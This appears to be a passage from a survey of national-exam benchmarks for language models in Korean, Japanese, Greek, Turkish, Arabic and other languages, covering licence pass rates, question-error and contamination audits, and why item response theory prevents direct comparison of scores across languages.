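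| **Licences passed** | 12 | 10 | 7 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its reasoning mode on, passed more exams than any other model. OpenAI's o1 had a slightly higher overall accuracy, but the difference was only about 11 questions out of 2,822, well within sampling error. While o1 did better on all five medical exams, both models scored far above 60% on them, so its higher scores there did not help it pass more exams. Claude did better on the bar exam, where it answered 84 of 150 questions correctly and needed 82 to pass.

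Most of the other failures seem to come from the 40% rule. A candidate who scores 95%, 95%, 90%, 85% and 35% in five subjects averages 80% and still fails. Claude averaged almost 79% on the public accountant exam, but no model passed it, so Claude must have scored below 40% in at least one subject.

Counting licences reveals weaknesses that an average would hide, but the count also depends on luck. If a subject has 25 questions and a model has a 50% chance of getting each one right, it will score below 40% about one time in nine. Claude's lead of two licences over o1 is therefore weak evidence that it is better for professional work.

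### Why models passed medicine and failed law

The difference between medicine and law is much larger than the difference between Claude and o1. Many models passed medical exams, and small open models passed only those. Most models failed the law exams. The contrast is especially clear in the pharmacist exam, which includes a law subject. Qwen3-235B, Llama-4-Maverick and o3-mini all scored above 85% overall but failed the exam because of that subject.

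The likely explanation is that medicine is much the same everywhere, while Korean law applies only in Korea. A comparison with translated MMLU questions supports this, since scores differed more in law than in medicine. But the bar exam may just be harder, as its pass mark for people is also lower, at 54% rather than 60%. The pharmacist example is better evidence because those models did well on the rest of the same exam.

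Reasoning helped much more in accounting than in law. DeepSeek R1, which reasons before answering, scored 17 points higher on the public accountant exam than the related DeepSeek V3, which does not. On the judicial scrivener exam, reasoning did not significantly improve most models' scores, and Claude's score fell from 55.56% to 50.00% with reasoning on. This fits HKMMLU's results, in which reasoning before answering helped slightly in STEM subjects but not in the humanities.

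The Korean model EXAONE 4.0 32B passed six exams with reasoning turned on, as many as Qwen3-235B, which is about seven times its size. Among open models, only EXAONE and DeepSeek R1 passed the customs broker exam. These results suggest that Korean training helped with professional knowledge, although LG develops both EXAONE and the benchmark.

None of these models passed a complete professional exam. KMMLU-Pro leaves out questions with several accepted answers, as well as images that annotators could not describe. Many of the licences also require a second or third stage with written answers, which KMMLU-Pro does not include. The bar exam's 54.2% cut-off comes from an exam with long written papers, so Claude's 56% on the multiple-choice part does not show that it would have passed the whole exam.

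### What 900,000 Japanese students answered

An average or a pass mark does not show what kinds of mistakes people make. *Human-Grounded Multimodal Benchmark with 900K-Scale Aggregated Student Response Distributions* (Takami, Tateisi and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that includes this information. The test has 44 questions in science, mathematics and Japanese from Japan's 2022 national assessment of ninth-graders, with results from 928,509 students. Official reports sort the answers to each question into types and give the share of students who gave each type.

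One question asks students to prove that two even numbers that differ by 4 always add up to a multiple of 4. The standard proof is 2n + (2n + 4) = 4(n + 1). Of the students, 20.0% gave this proof, and another 2.0% left the sum as 4n + 4 and argued correctly from there. Some students set up the sum correctly but simplified it to 8n, and 19.6% wrote nothing. A success rate would count both of these last groups as failing, although a teacher would help them in different ways.

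With this data, researchers could check whether models make the same mistakes as students. If they do, common student errors might help predict where a model will fail. Takami and colleagues leave that comparison for future work and compare models only with the share of students who answered correctly. The table averages their results for nine closed models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The students' multiple-choice figures are calculated from the published averages.

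| Subject | Number of questions (multiple-choice / open) | Students, multiple-choice | Students, open | Models, multiple-choice | Models, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 11 / 10 | 42% | 58% | 65% | 62% |
| Mathematics | 4 / 10 | 49% | 53% | 83% | 73% |
| Japanese | 5 / 4 | 68% | 71% | 82% | 28% |

The models beat the students everywhere except on the open questions in Japanese, where even the best models scored only 37.5%. Students did about equally well on multiple-choice and open questions in Japanese, so their average on the first was a good guide to their average on the second. For the models, the multiple-choice average would have overestimated the open-question average by more than 50 points.

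The comparison is only an illustration because it includes just four open questions in Japanese. The models failed to write kanji from dictation, and when a question required them to quote a sentence from an image, some made up a plausible one. Their problem may therefore have been partly with reading images rather than with Japanese. Two authors graded the open answers. The prompts usually left out the full text of the multiple-choice options, which may have lowered some of the models' scores.

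### Skills that multiple-choice exams leave out

Licensing exams can be fairly short because examiners can test some of a human candidate's skills and reasonably assume the rest. Someone who has learned enough to pass a pharmacy exam, for example, can usually also explain a prescription and notice when a question makes no sense. This assumption is riskier for language models, which can be very good at recalling facts and poor at a related task that people find easy.

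Greek entrance exams allow a more direct test of this assumption. Kyriazi, Kasoura and Prokopidis (2026), in *Pass or Fail?*, collected 1,540 questions from Greece's national university entrance exams. Only 29% of these are multiple-choice or true/false, so a benchmark limited to those formats would miss most of the exam. The table gives zero-shot results on the public questions:

| Model | Multiple-choice and true/false | Short answers | Open answers |
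|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 72.54% | 28.70% | 74.01% |
| Qwen3-32B | 66.06% | 23.86% | 75.49% |
| Krikri-8B | 56.74% | 15.57% | 59.33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.48% | 11.89% | 30.81% |

Krikri, the Greek-trained version of Llama-3.1-8B, beats the original by 7 points on the multiple-choice and true/false questions, the same margin as on GreekMMLU, but by almost 29 points on open answers. Multiple-choice scores seem to miss much of what Krikri gained from its additional training, probably the ability to write a good answer in Greek. In mathematics, Krikri leads by 42 points on open answers but trails by 6 on the multiple-choice and true/false questions. The 6-point gap means little, because Llama got 19 of the 31 questions right and Krikri got 17.

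Comparing scores across formats is less reliable. Gemma-3-27B graded the open answers and sometimes gave partial credit for effort alone. Short answers had to match the official solution under fixed rules, and some of the low scores seem to reflect problems with the output format. When Kyriazi and colleagues added five solved examples, Llama's short-answer score fell from 11.89% to 0.41%, even though the examples could not have made it know less. The test also leaves out essays because there were no official answers to grade them against.

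Multiple-choice questions can also understate a model's ability. On mathematics questions from a second set of Greek exams, used for admission to selective schools, Qwen3-32B scored 52.09% when it had to choose an option and 88.91% when it wrote out an answer. Writing out the steps may have helped, as chain-of-thought prompting helped GPT-4o in Turkish mathematics.

Er, Kesen and colleagues (2026), in *CETVEL*, tested a wider range of skills in Turkish. Their suite has 23 tasks, including summarising, translating and correcting grammar as well as multiple-choice questions from TurkishMMLU and other sources. The scores below use a different measure for each kind of task, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful:

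| Model | Multiple choice | Grammar correction | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, tuned | 60.1 | 44.1 | 84.3 |
| Aya-Expanse-32B | 55.6 | 4.5 | 87.6 |
| Cere-Llama-3-8B | 44.8 | 46.0 | 72.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 43.0 | 34.1 | 81.6 |

Cere-Llama-3-8B is a version of Llama-3-8B that a Turkish company tuned on Turkish instructions. It scores only 2 points higher than the original on multiple choice but 12 points higher on grammar correction, where it also outscores a model almost nine times its size. Its translation score is 9 points lower than the original's. Aya-Expanse-32B, a general multilingual model, translates best of the four models but almost completely fails at grammar correction.

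Among the ten models with the highest overall averages, the rankings on multiple choice and grammar correction have a correlation of −0.33, so models that did better on one tended to do slightly worse on the other. Selection explains part of this, because a model that is weak on one task must be strong on others to make the top ten. Still, a high rank on multiple choice did not guarantee a high rank on grammar correction.

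The results for closed models are harder to interpret. On samples of 100 questions per task, GPT-5 scored 81.9 on multiple choice, but only 29.0 on grammar correction and 25.6 on summarising, where Llama-3.3-70B scored 58.8. Er and colleagues limited answers in the writing tasks to 64 tokens. If that limit also applied to GPT-5, which reasons before it answers, it could have cut off many of its replies.

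## Audits of question errors and training-data leakage

The scores so far are meaningful only if the questions are sound and the models had not already learned the answers. Researchers have tested both assumptions, most thoroughly for KMMLU. Guijin Son, the KMMLU paper's first author, and colleagues noticed no further errors when they read through the test set to remove copyrighted text. But in 2025 *From KMMLU-Redux to Pro*, which Son co-wrote, reported errors in 7.66% of the test questions.

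### What the KMMLU audit counted

The auditors searched for duplicates with an algorithm that finds the longest sequence two texts share. They found 5.36% duplication within the test set, and another 5.46% of the test overlapped with KMMLU's training set, which developers may use freely.

The duplicates within the test do little harm to an overall score, widening its margin of error by only a few percent. The overlap with the training set matters more. A developer who trained on the official training set, with no intention of cheating, would show the model about 1,900 test questions with their answers. A model that would otherwise score 60% would gain about 2 points if it learned all of them.

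The auditors also looked for four types of error. A text-matching rule found the leaked answers, and GPT-4o labelled the other three types.

| Error type | What is wrong | Questions | Share of test | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked answer | The question states its own answer | 42 | 0.1% | Raises them |
| Ill-posed question | A table, image or other necessary information is missing | 512 | 1.5% | Lowers them |
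| Notation error | Mathematical or chemical notation is wrong | 846 | 2.4% | Lowers them |
| Poor clarity | Grammar, spelling or spacing is faulty | 1,284 | 3.7% | Lowers them |

The four counts add up to exactly 7.66% of the test, so either no question had two kinds of error or the auditors counted some questions twice.

This figure probably includes many harmless faults. GPT-4o's instructions give stray spaces between syllables as an example of bad grammar, and "m2" for "m²" as an example of bad notation. Almost 80% of the flagged questions have only a notation or clarity problem, and a good model can often work out what such a question means. Only about 1.6% of the test has a leaked answer or lacks necessary information.

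But the audit also could not detect wrong answer keys, which may be the most damaging fault, because the published prompt gave GPT-4o only the question, not the official answer. KMMLU includes exams from as early as 1999, and some answers about Korean regulations have probably gone out of date since. The true share of seriously faulty questions could therefore be lower or higher than 7.66%.

### How much the errors change a score

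The models did much better on questions with leaked answers than on sound ones. A model can copy a leaked answer without knowing the subject. All the models tested did worse on ill-posed questions than on sound ones. Even a model that knows the subject may have to guess when a question is ill-posed.

The auditors compared different questions instead of testing the same questions before and after repair. Questions with a missing diagram probably come mostly from technical subjects, which may be harder anyway, so the errors may not explain all of the difference.

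Leaked and ill-posed questions have little effect on a model's total KMMLU score. Take a model that scores 60% on sound questions. If it answers all 42 leaked questions correctly, it gains about 17 correct answers out of 35,030 questions, or 0.05 percentage points. If it falls to the chance level of 25% on the 512 ill-posed questions, it loses 0.5 percentage points. In this example, the ill-posed questions lower the score about ten times as much as the leaked questions raise it.

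### Why two leakage tests disagreed

Contamination means that a model's training data included test questions or answers. The 2025 auditors used a program to search for runs of words that appear in both KMMLU's questions and the Korean part of FineWeb2, a large public collection of web text that developers use for training. The program flagged 1.88% of KMMLU.

Son and colleagues looked for signs of memorisation in the models' behaviour. They had GPT-4 Turbo paraphrase 2,000 test questions twice, then measured the perplexity of eight open models on the original and paraphrased wording. Perplexity is lower when text is more predictable to a model, so a memorised question should have unusually low perplexity in its original wording. All eight models had lower perplexity on the paraphrases. Qwen-72B, for example, averaged 10.8 on the originals and 7.2 on the paraphrases. Son and colleagues concluded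 that the models were not familiar with the original questions.

This conclusion seems too strong, because language models tend to write smooth, predictable text. GPT-4 Turbo's paraphrase of a question may have a lower perplexity than the original even if the model being tested has seen the original. As a control, Son and colleagues could have paraphrased new questions that no model had seen and checked whether perplexity fell by more on those than on KMMLU.

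The perplexity test would also have missed leakage on the small scale that the search of FineWeb2 found, because it relies on an average. If Qwen-72B had perfectly memorised 1.88% of the questions, so that their perplexity was 1, the lowest possible value, its average over all the original questions would fall by less than 0.2, far less than the 3.5-point difference between originals and paraphrases.

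Son and colleagues could not measure perplexity for closed models, so they cut each text at five random points and checked whether the model could continue it word for word. On the next three tokens, GPT-4 averaged 0.4% accuracy and HyperCLOVA X averaged 1.4%. But HyperCLOVA X did much better on 69 questions. In one, it correctly continued a rule that a large mechanical car park needs a free space at least 1 metre wide next to its turning device. Son and colleagues saw such cases as possible leakage from websites that reproduce parts of exams. The model might also have learned the rule from the building regulations themselves, which would be legitimate knowledge.

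A search of web text has the opposite weakness. It can show that a passage was available online, but not that a particular model trained on it or remembered it. A matching passage may also come from a law that the exam quotes, or appear without the answer. Neither approach would reliably detect a model that had learned translated or reworded questions.

The two results are therefore compatible. Some KMMLU questions were on the web, but the models of early 2024 do not seem to have memorised the whole test. A model that otherwise scored 60% would gain less than a percentage point even if it had learned all of the 1.88%.

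### KMMLU-Redux

The auditors used their findings to build KMMLU-Redux, a smaller and cleaner version of KMMLU. They kept only national technical exams that require a bachelor's degree or at least nine years of work experience, and used the most recent exam for each of 100 qualifications. They then ran small language models (seven according to the paper's text, eight according to a footnote) on the questions and dropped every question that at least four of them answered correctly, which removed 38.6%. They also reviewed the questions by hand and removed duplicates and questions found in web text. The final set has 2,587 questions.

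Dropping easy questions lowers scores even when a model has not changed. Suppose a model scores 85% before this step and answers 97% of the easy questions correctly. Its score on the remaining questions is

(0.85 − 0.386 × 0.97) / 0.614,

or about 77%. A newspaper that compared an old KMMLU score of 85% with a new KMMLU-Redux score of 77% could report a decline that never happened.

Models ranked almost the same on KMMLU and KMMLU-Redux, with a rank correlation of 0.995, which suggests that KMMLU's errors had not seriously distorted its ranking. But a correlation this high is easier to reach when the models range from very weak to very strong, and models with similar scores could still have changed places.

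As with KMMLU-Hard, the ranking is least reliable for the models used in selecting the questions. KMMLU-Pro, the licensing-exam test from the same team, did not go through this filter.

| Model | Used to select questions? | KMMLU-Redux | KMMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | Yes | 25.09% | 32.86% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | Yes | 24.74% | 33.27% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Yes | 17.59% | 25.53% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | No | 28.99% | 30.42% |
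| Llama 3.1 8B | No | 31.89% | 33.81% |

Qwen3-1.7B scores almost 4 points higher than Gemma 3 4B on KMMLU-Redux but more than 2 points lower on KMMLU-Pro. The auditors warn that scores are biased for the models used to select the questions.

The filter may also put Korean models at a slight disadvantage. Four of the eight small models in the footnote come from Korean developers, so the filter would treat a question that only these four answered correctly as easy and remove it. Korean training may help with some of the questions removed this way.

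### Error rates in other languages

CMMLU checked 5% of the questions in each subject online and estimated that about 2% of all its questions had a wrong answer key or no correct option. The sample had about 580 questions, so the true figure could be from 1% to 3%.

Zhang and colleagues also found an error rate of about 2% in GreekMMLU, after three experts checked a random 5% of each task. They corrected the errors they found, but the same rate in the other 95% would leave about 400 faulty questions. The team also found and corrected errors in 3.8% of the questions from unofficial sources, but assumed that official sources were reliable.

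Two outside teams have since audited ArabicMMLU. In *Are Arabic Benchmarks Reliable?*, AlQadi, Alzubaidi and colleagues (2026) used Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3 to rate each question against ten criteria. If either model gave a question fewer than seven points, or the two disagreed significantly, native Arabic speakers reviewed it. They discarded 436 of 14,163 questions, or 3.1%. Some had no correct option, and others had unreadable characters or referred to a missing table.

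AlQadi and colleagues discarded more than 80% of the questions in some ArabicMMLU subjects, probably because of how the source files were processed, so scores in those subjects are almost meaningless. The subjects must be small, since the discarded questions total only 436 across the whole test, and they barely affect a micro average. But each of the 40 subjects contributes 2.5% of a macro average, so even two of these subjects would matter to it.

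National exams can produce much cleaner data. The same procedure removed only one of 13,986 questions from a benchmark based on Saudi Arabia's general aptitude test.

*Jais 3* used three language models as judges and removed a question only if all three marked it as faulty. It removed 765 of ArabicMMLU's 14,455 test questions, or 5.3%, mostly because of wrong answer keys. One question gives 15 as the number of NATO members, which was true until 1982, but the alliance now has 32.

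| Benchmark | Who checked | Method | Share faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMMLU | Its builders | 5% sample, checked online | About 2% |
| GreekMMLU | Zhang and colleagues | 5% sample, checked by experts | About 2% |
| ArabicMMLU | AlQadi and colleagues | Two models, then native speakers | 3.1% |
| ArabicMMLU | *Jais 3* developers | Three models | 5.3% |
| KMMLU | *From KMMLU-Redux to Pro* team | GPT-4o and text matching | 7.66% |

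The teams counted different faults, so these figures do not show that Korean questions are worse than Chinese ones. The CMMLU estimate covers errors in the answer key and questions with no correct option, while most of the Korean figure comes from bad notation and grammar. Even the two audits of the same benchmark, ArabicMMLU, differ by more than 2 points.

Letting language models decide which questions to remove is risky. If all three judge models make the same mistake about Moroccan law, they may discard a good question that would have exposed it. Their errors probably overlap more than those of three independent experts would, so their agreement is weaker evidence. *Jais 3* published the discarded questions, so Arabic speakers can check whether any were good.

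Removing faulty questions also raises scores. A model that scores 85% on the full ArabicMMLU but only 30% on the 5.3% of questions removed would score 88% on the cleaned version. The *Jais 3* scores of about 89% are therefore not directly comparable with older scores on the original test.

The name "ArabicMMLU" is used for both the exam benchmark by Koto and colleagues and an Arabic translation of the English MMLU. *From Guidelines to Practice* (2025) rates the translation, giving it 3.4 out of 10 for cultural values and 6.5 for correctness of information.

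Nobody seems to have published a similar audit of TurkishMMLU. *TabiBERT* (2025), which introduces a Turkish language model and a set of tests, describes inconsistent annotations and unclear labels in widely used Turkish datasets. Those problems are a reason to check TurkishMMLU, but they are not evidence about the ministry's exam questions.

### A two-point gap near the top

Suppose model A scores 92% and model B 90% on a test the size of KMMLU. Sampling error is about a third of a point for each score, too small to explain the gap. But if 7.66% of the questions are faulty, the gap may not show which model knows more.

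Say A gets 80% of the faulty questions right and B gets 50%. This difference alone gives A an advantage of 2.3 points in the total score. On the sound questions, A's accuracy is

(92 − 0.0766 × 80) / 0.9234 = 93.0%,

and the same calculation gives B 93.3%. B is slightly better on the questions that work properly, even though A leads by two points overall. In general, faulty questions can account for the whole gap if A leads by at least 26 points on them, since 2/0.0766 is about 26.

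Such a large difference is unlikely if most of the faults are stray spaces and badly printed units, because two strong models would probably handle those about equally well. The leaked and ill-posed questions make up only 1.6% of the test, so they could not account for a two-point gap on their own. But if another 2% of the questions had wrong answer keys, a 56-point lead on these three kinds of faulty questions together would be enough to produce the gap.

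A large lead on questions with wrong answer keys would be suspicious, because a model that knows the subject should usually choose the right answer and lose the point. A model that has seen the key in training can give the keyed answer instead. On a test with 2% wrong keys, a model with perfect knowledge would score about 98%, so a score of 99.5% would suggest contamination more than exceptional knowledge.

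Faulty questions are not yet a practical problem for KMMLU, where the highest published score in January 2026 was 75.2%. They matter more for ArabicMMLU, where three leading models score within a quarter of a point of each other. Even if only 1% of the remaining questions were faulty, a 25-point difference between models on those questions would be enough to explain the gap.

### Private and renewed tests

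GreekMMLU keeps 4,948 questions private to prevent developers from training on the whole test. Zhang and colleagues found that models' scores on the public and private questions correlated above 0.98 in every subject group. Models therefore rank in much the same order on both sets.

The correlation does not rule out contamination. If every model had learned some of the public questions and gained 5 points on that set, the correlation would be unchanged. A better test is whether a model scores higher on the public questions than on the private ones. With sets of this size and scores around 93%, a difference of more than about 0.8 points would be hard to explain by sampling error.

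This comparison would still miss leakage from the original exams, because the private questions come from the same exams as the public ones, and many of those exams were already online. A model that learned from the original papers would have an advantage on both sets. Splitting a collection at random can also leave near-copies in both parts, as happened with KMMLU's training and test sets. In addition, nobody outside the team can check the private questions for errors.

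KMMLU-Pro's planned yearly updates use new exams. A model can't have trained on an exam written after its training ended, and official exams should have few errors in their answer keys. Preparing the first edition took eight working days and cost about $14,000, which is affordable for a large company but a lot for many university groups.

The team found no KMMLU-Pro questions in FineWeb2 or in KMMLU's training and validation sets. This is encouraging, but companies also train on other data. About 29% of the questions came from datasets that other researchers published in 2024 for four medical and legal licences. Contamination could have helped the models pass the medical exams, but it would not explain why most models failed the bar exam, which also came from a published dataset.

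Using new exam editions also protects against leakage only for a short time. Once an edition is public, later models can train on it, so a 2026 model may have seen the 2025 edition. Exam boards sometimes reuse old questions, so even a new exam may contain some that a model has seen. A higher score on a later edition could mean that the model is better or just that the exam was easier that year.

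## Why scores on two national exams cannot be compared directly

GPT-4 scored 71% on CMMLU and 60% on KMMLU, so it is tempting to conclude that the model was better in Chinese than in Korean. That may be true, but the two scores are very weak evidence for it, because the tests differ in much more than language:

| | CMMLU | KMMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Exam papers, mock exams and quizzes, from elementary school to professional level | Almost entirely occupational licensing exams |
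| Selection by difficulty | None by human success rate | The 14% of questions with the lowest success rates |
| Subjects | 67, including Chinese food culture | 45, including gas technology |
| Options | Four | Four, after the builders adjusted questions with more |
| Estimated share of faulty questions | About 2% | 7.66%, including minor faults |

Each team also wrote its own prompts and scoring program. About half a year passed between the two tests, so the teams may have used different versions of GPT-4.

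Researchers could correct for some of these differences, such as the number of answer options. Difficulty is a bigger problem, because they cannot tell from the scores alone how much harder one exam is than the other.

### Ability and difficulty

Exam boards often analyse their tests with item response theory, which estimates how able each examinee is and how hard each question is from the pattern of right and wrong answers. The simplest version is the Rasch model. With an allowance for guessing, it gives the probability of a right answer as

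P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−(a − b))),

where a is the examinee's ability, b is the item difficulty (how hard the question is, apart from who answers it) and c is the guessing rate, 0.25 with four options. If ability equals difficulty, the examinee has an even chance of knowing the answer and an expected score of 62.5%.

Suppose a language model takes national exams in two languages:

| | Ability | Item difficulty | Ability minus difficulty | Expected score |
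|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language A | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 80% |
| Language B | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 62.5% |

The model is more able in language B but scores 17 points lower there, because the exam is so much harder.

The formula uses only the difference between ability and difficulty, a − b. A score of 80% therefore fits an ability of 0.5 on questions of difficulty −0.5 as well as it fits an ability of 3 on questions of difficulty 2. Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026) note in *The Masked Advantage* that adding the same number to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the probabilities unchanged. They set the average difficulty to zero to get a single solution.

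That works well within one set of questions. But if researchers did it separately for CMMLU and KMMLU, zero would mean the average Chinese question on one scale and the average Korean question on the other. Cook and Eignor (1991) explain in *IRT Equating Methods*, a teaching module for exam specialists, why estimates from separate analyses have to be put on the same scale before anyone compares them.

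Testing more models or adding more questions does not make scores on two national exams comparable. A million Korean questions would almost eliminate the margin of error, but researchers could still add 5 to every model's Korean ability and to every Korean question's difficulty without changing any prediction.

### How much harder KMMLU would have to be

By the same formula, if all questions within a test are equally hard, GPT-4's score of 70.95% on CMMLU puts its ability 0.46 units above the difficulty of the questions, and its score of 59.95% on KMMLU puts it 0.14 units below. GPT-4 would therefore be equally able in both languages if the KMMLU questions were about 0.6 units harder than the CMMLU questions.

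Selecting hard questions can easily produce a difference of this size. On the TurkishMMLU sample, GPT-4o scored 88.2% overall and 80.1% on the hard questions, a drop of 0.65 units after correcting for guessing among five options. For Llama-3 70B, the drop was about 1.1 units. KMMLU selected its questions even more strictly.

The effect of this selection on GPT-4's Korean score is unknown, since Son and colleagues found no clear relationship between human and model accuracy on KMMLU. The selection could account for the whole gap between GPT-4's Korean and Chinese scores, or for more than the gap, in which case GPT-4 was better in Korean than in Chinese.

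### How exam boards link two tests

Exam boards have a milder version of this problem every year. A new edition of an exam has new questions, and candidates should not fail because their edition was harder. Moses (2025), in *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*, describes several ways to collect the data needed to adjust scores for differences in difficulty.

An exam board can compare the difficulty of two tests by giving both to the same people. If they average 70% on one test and 60% on the other, the second test is harder, because their ability has not changed. Half of them can take the tests in reverse order, so that practice and tiredness affect both tests equally. Alternatively, the board can divide candidates at random into two large groups, which should have almost the same average ability, and give each group a different test.

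If the groups may differ in ability, the two tests can include some of the same questions, called anchor questions. Suppose each group scores 70% on its own test, but the first group scores 60% on the anchor questions and the second scores 75%. By the Rasch formula, ignoring guessing, the second group is about 0.7 units more able. Since both groups scored 70% on their own tests, the second group's test must be about 0.7 units harder.

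Cambridge Assessment's *The biggest equating study in the world ever* compares 69 techniques for equating exam scores. The researchers split each of 1,000 real exams into two forms that shared 18% to 40% of their questions, whereas CMMLU and KMMLU share none.

Linking is also harder when the tests have different purposes. Two editions of an annual exam follow the same plan for content and difficulty, so a board can aim for interchangeable scores. In 1997 the US Congress asked the National Research Council, an advisory body, whether a single scale could link the country's existing commercial and state school tests. An interim report from the National Academies Press describes "formidable barriers", including differences in content, format, age group and scoring. Those tests at least came from one country, and most of their test-takers were learning similar things in the same language.

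A good conversion between two tests should also not depend on who took them. A conversion between CMMLU and KMMLU probably would, because KMMLU would look easier relative to CMMLU when the test takers are Korean models than when they are Chinese models.

### Why a model that takes both exams does not link them

Scores on two tests can be compared through students who take both, because a student who takes two physics tests in the same week has about the same ability in both. GPT-4 took both exams, but its scores can't be used this way. A language model may be much more able in Chinese than in Korean, and the comparison is supposed to measure that difference.

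GPT-4's 11-point gap between the Chinese and Korean exams could mean that KMMLU is harder or that GPT-4 is worse in Korean, and researchers cannot tell which from the scores alone. Averaging over 50 models would not solve this, because all 50 may have learned from more Chinese than Korean text.

*When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026), a study of how misleading hints affect models, found a similar gap. The models averaged 62% on English questions from MMLU-Pro and 48% on questions in Indian languages from IndicMMLU-Pro. The study does not attribute the gap to language, because the two sets may also differ in origin, subjects, difficulty and answer options.

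The study also groups questions by how many of the other models answered them correctly. This gives a rough measure of difficulty within each set, but it would not make the languages comparable. If half the models miss a Hindi question, the question may be hard, or it may be easy and the models poor at Hindi.

Human success rates do not solve the problem either, because Korean licence candidates and Chinese school pupils are not random groups from one population.

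### Translated questions as anchors

Researchers can make their own anchors by translating a set of questions into both languages. Zhang, Fei and colleagues translated questions from CMMLU, KMMLU and other benchmarks into English. They assumed that a question is equally hard in both languages, so they treated any difference in a model's accuracy as a difference in ability. Native speakers rated the translations, and the team kept only the good ones. The share of translations with serious errors ranged from 0% for Telugu to 7% for Nepali.

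A good translation of a question can still be easier or harder than the original. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, tested about 100 models on English MMLU questions and their translations into six languages. They used the questions with the most stable difficulty rankings as anchors to correct for some languages being harder for models overall. After that correction, 32% of the other questions were still significantly easier or harder than in English. The share was highest in Swahili, at 69%. The average shift in difficulty, up or down, was 1.5 units.

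Random shifts partly cancel out over many questions, but linking two exams would take many anchors. If translation between Chinese and Korean caused shifts of the same average size, and the shifts followed a bell curve, a link based on 30 anchors would be uncertain by about 0.7 units either way, more than the 0.6 units between GPT-4's two results. With 300 anchors, the uncertainty would fall to about 0.2 units. These uncertainty figures are probably too high, because some of the measured shift must be estimation error, and all the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters.

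A shift that affects every question equally is harder to deal with. If translation made every question half a unit harder, the results would look exactly as if the models' ability had fallen by half a unit. Even comparisons based on translated anchors therefore have to assume that translation leaves average difficulty unchanged. That assumption is still much more plausible than assuming that a Korean gas technician's exam and a Chinese school exam are equally hard.

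### Which comparisons are valid

Rankings within one language do not require a link. Every model answers the same questions, so their difficulty cancels out when one model's result is subtracted from another's:

(a₁ − b) − (a₂ − b) = a₁ − a₂.

GPT-4 was therefore better than LLaMA2-70B at the questions in KMMLU, however hard they were. Successive versions of a model can be compared on the same test for the same reason. Both comparisons require similar prompts and scoring.

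It is also possible to compare one model's lead over another in two languages:

| | CMMLU | KMMLU |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 70.95% | 59.95% |
| LLaMA2-70B | 53.21% | 40.28% |
| GPT-4's lead in points | 17.7 | 19.7 |
| GPT-4's lead in units of ability | 0.96 | 1.23 |

GPT-4's lead seems to have been about a quarter of a unit larger in Korean. This does not mean GPT-4 was better in Korean than in Chinese, because LLaMA2, whose training text was only 0.06% Korean, may have been especially weak in Korean.

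Comparing leads also requires the questions in both tests to separate strong models from weak ones equally well. A more general version of the formula replaces a − b with k(a − b), where k is the question's discrimination, or how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. A vaguely worded question may have a low k, because strong models do little better on it than weak ones. If k had been 27% higher for the Korean questions than for the Chinese ones, GPT-4's true lead would have been the same in both languages.

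A test can also separate models poorly because its questions vary a lot in difficulty. Two models with abilities of 0 and 1 would score 62.5% and 79.8% on a four-option test where every question has a difficulty of 0. If half the questions had a difficulty of −2 and the other half 2, the models would score 62.5% and 70.8%. The same difference in ability produces a lead of 17 points on the first test and 8 on the second.

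Dhar and colleagues found that a question's discrimination carries over poorly when the question is translated. The average correlation between languages was only about 0.10, compared with about 0.5 for difficulty. These correlations are for individual questions, so two whole tests could still have similar average discrimination. But there is little reason to expect that of two unrelated exams when even translated questions differ so much.

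TurkishMMLU shows how much a lead can vary even within one language. In the results above, GPT-4o led Llama-3 70B by 1.6 units on the whole sample and by 2.0 on the hard questions. GPT-4's extra quarter of a unit in Korean is smaller than this 0.4-unit difference, so it is weak evidence of any real change.

A lead that one model has over another in one language but not in a second is much better evidence than a difference in the size of the lead. Exams differ in how well they separate stronger models from weaker ones, which can make a lead look larger or smaller but cannot create one between two equally able models.

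### What a common format solves

Some benchmarks combine exams from several languages in a common format. *INCLUDE* (Romanou, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) contains 197,243 questions from 1,926 local exams in 44 languages. *TUMLU* (Isbarov, Akhundjanova and colleagues, 2025) has 38,139 school-level questions in eight languages of the Turkic family, which includes Turkish, Kazakh and Uzbek. *MILU* (Verma, Khan and colleagues, 2024) has 79,617 questions in ten Indian languages and English. *EuraGovExam* (Kim, Gil and colleagues, 2026) has over 8,000 questions from civil-service exams in South Korea, Japan, Taiwan, India and the European Union.

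| Collection | Much the same in every language | Still different |
|---|---|---|
| INCLUDE | Four options, prompts, maximum sample size | Exam difficulty, mix of subjects |
| TUMLU | School level, main subjects, usually 100 questions per subject | Difficulty, style of question, some missing subjects |
| MILU | 41 subjects, no more than four options | Difficulty, share of translated questions |
| EuraGovExam | Scanned images, one instruction, one scoring program | Difficulty, mix of subjects, page layout, number of options |

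A common format removes several differences between CMMLU and KMMLU, but none of the four collections puts the difficulty of its exams on a single scale.

### INCLUDE

About 40% of INCLUDE comes from earlier benchmarks, including CMMLU, ArabicMMLU and TurkishMMLU, so it inherits many of their differences. For their main tests, Romanou and colleagues used at most 550 questions per language, with up to 500 on regional subjects and up to 50 on science, technology and mathematics. They left out questions with fewer than four options and removed options from those with more than four.

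GPT-4o scored 77.3% on this sample with five solved examples. Its results also show how the mix of subjects can affect an average. In Greek, it averaged 71.3% but scored only 54.1% on medical licensing questions. Suppose a model scored 54% on medical questions and 75% on everything else in two languages. If medicine made up 40% of the questions in one language and 10% in the other, the model would average 67% in the first and 73% in the second, even though it was equally good in both. Romanou and colleagues acknowledge that exam difficulty and the mix of subjects vary between languages.

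The same settings can affect languages differently. When the limit on GPT-4o's answers was raised from 50 to 512 tokens, its average score rose by only 3.1%, but its score rose by 17.2% in Uzbek and 13.1% in Armenian, and hardly changed in many other languages. In the languages with the largest gains, the model often explained the question before answering it, so the 50-token limit cut off its reply. From the 50-token scores alone, a reader might have blamed GPT-4o's knowledge of Uzbek for errors that came mostly from cut-off answers.

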